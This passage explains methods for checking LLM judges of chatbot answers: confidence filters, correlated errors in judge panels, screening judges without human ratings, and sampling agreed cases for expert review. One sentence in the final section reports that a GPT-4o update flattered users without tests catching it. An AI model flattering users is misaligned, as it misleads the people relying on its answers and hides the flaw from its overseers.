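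A later method, *SCOPE* (2026), combines the judge's preferences with the answers shown in both orders before measuring its confidence, so that a strong position bias doesn't look like certainty. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web when its confidence is low and flags the answer for a person only if its confidence stays low. The search suits disagreements that come from missing information.

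In *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026) measured how many of a judge's errors such a filter can catch. Their judge compares a chatbot's answer with a reference answer by working through a few questions, and gives a confidence for each step. A program multiplies these confidences, and any answer that scores below a threshold, such as 0.4, goes to a person. In one example, the chatbot was asked what coins a treasure contained and replied only that it "included silver coins", while the reference answer also gave their number, dates and the kings they depicted. The judge's confidences were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to about 0.1. The human raters disagreed about this answer too.

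On 300 questions about Vietnamese news, the filter flagged less than 30% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, including more than 90% of its errors. It worked much worse for Gemini 1.5 Pro, flagging about 45% of verdicts and catching about 60% of errors. The researchers set the threshold by hand, so a developer would have to find a suitable one for each judge. The filter is also more likely to flag long checks because it multiplies the scores for each step. Four steps at 0.8 give 0.41, but a fifth lowers the result to 0.33, which sends the answer to a person even though no step was especially doubtful.

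All these filters miss errors that the judge makes with confidence. A user's complaint or vote can reveal some of these errors, so people should review answers where users and the judge disagree, as well as those where the judge is uncertain.

### Why a panel of judges is smaller than it looks

A developer can also have several judges vote and send people the answers that split the panel. But a panel's votes are worth less than their number suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

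*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on pairs of chatbot answers where the better answer was known.

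| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six strong models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Some of these errors may be defensible, since the sample deliberately included sentences that people read differently. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

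Models from different companies still share errors. The three strong models in the table were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding small models made the votes more independent, though not always more accurate. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

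Shared errors can also make a small difference between chatbots look certain. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs, a developer might count 1,000 separate results. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs, and in up to 28% of them, counting this way produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair was counted only once.

A split panel is still a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. A person who checked every split item would have found about 90% of the panel's errors, but only by reading 68% of the items.

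Judges with different biases should make better panels. Of the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three favoured longer answers and one didn't. A single figure for agreement with people would not show this difference. If a panel's first judge favours longer answers, the judge that doesn't is a better second member than another that does.

### Screening judges before people have rated anything

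Developers sometimes have no human ratings. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the choice of LLM judge before involving experts. They had trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students. Five judges scored 1,200 of the models' answers on seven criteria, including correctness, safety and hallucination (invented facts).

| Stage | What the researchers checked | What they found |
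|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | Which qualities a judge can score from written instructions | Seven usable criteria |
| 2. Audit | Missing, invalid or constant scores, and reactions to broken answers | 35 answers that hit the length limit, nearly all with repeated or unrelated text |
| 3. Compare | Whether three local judges agreed with two commercial ones as well as those two agreed with each other | One local judge fell short on six of seven criteria, and the researchers dropped it |
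| 4. Test for bias | Whether judges favoured models from their own family | No clear favouritism |
| 5. Test the decision | Whether the judges agreed on the better coach | No clear winner |
| 6. Ask experts | Whether the judges' scores match experts' | Not yet done |

The audit revealed problems that average scores would have hidden. Granite 4.2 30B, the judge that the researchers later dropped, gave the broken answers almost the same relevance score as the others (0.98 and 0.99). GPT-6.1 Sol rated the broken answers slightly more complete than normal ones.

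GPT-6.1 Sol also flagged hallucinations in 39 answers where none of the other four judges did. It may have been too strict, or it may have detected hallucinations that the others missed. A dental hygienist could settle this, but more judges of the same kind couldn't, so the experts could usefully start with those 39 answers. Similarly, in the third stage, a local judge that is right where both commercial judges are wrong would appear less accurate, so the screening can find faulty judges but can't show that a judge is accurate.

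### Checking answers on which everyone agrees

Checking only disputed answers will miss any error that users and the judge share. A similar shared error occurred with the GPT-4o update, when neither OpenAI's tests nor its trial users revealed the model's flattery.

Medical researchers have long known about this problem. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical tests, gives an example with 220 people. A new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of them and disagree on nine. A definitive test of those nine shows that the new test is right in eight. If researchers assumed that the other 211 results were correct, the new test would seem to detect 45 of 46 sick people, or 98%. In fact, both tests are wrong on seven of the 211, and the new test detects only 44 of 51 sick people, or 86%.

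The FDA therefore advises researchers to check at least some of the agreed cases. A 2019 review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also advises against checking only the disputed ones, though it recommends more research on how well the alternatives work. One alternative is to check every disputed case and a random sample of the agreed ones, an approach that *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* traces to a 1998 proposal by Meier.

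The same design works for chatbot answers. Suppose a user and a judge have each marked 1,000 answers as acceptable or not, and they agree on 800. An expert checks all 200 disputed answers and finds that the judge was wrong on 80. The expert also checks 100 of the agreed answers, chosen at random, and finds that both sides were wrong on six. Each agreed answer in the sample stands for eight, so the estimate of the judge's errors is

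80 + 8 × 6 = 128

The judge is therefore wrong on about 12.8% of answers, whereas counting only the disputed answers would give 8%. Because the sample contains only six shared errors, the true figure could be from about 10% to 18%. Even if the expert had found no shared errors, up to about 3% of the agreed answers, or 24 of the 800, could still be wrong. The expert should read the disputed and agreed answers in a mixed order, without seeing the ratings, so that knowing which are disputed doesn't influence the result.
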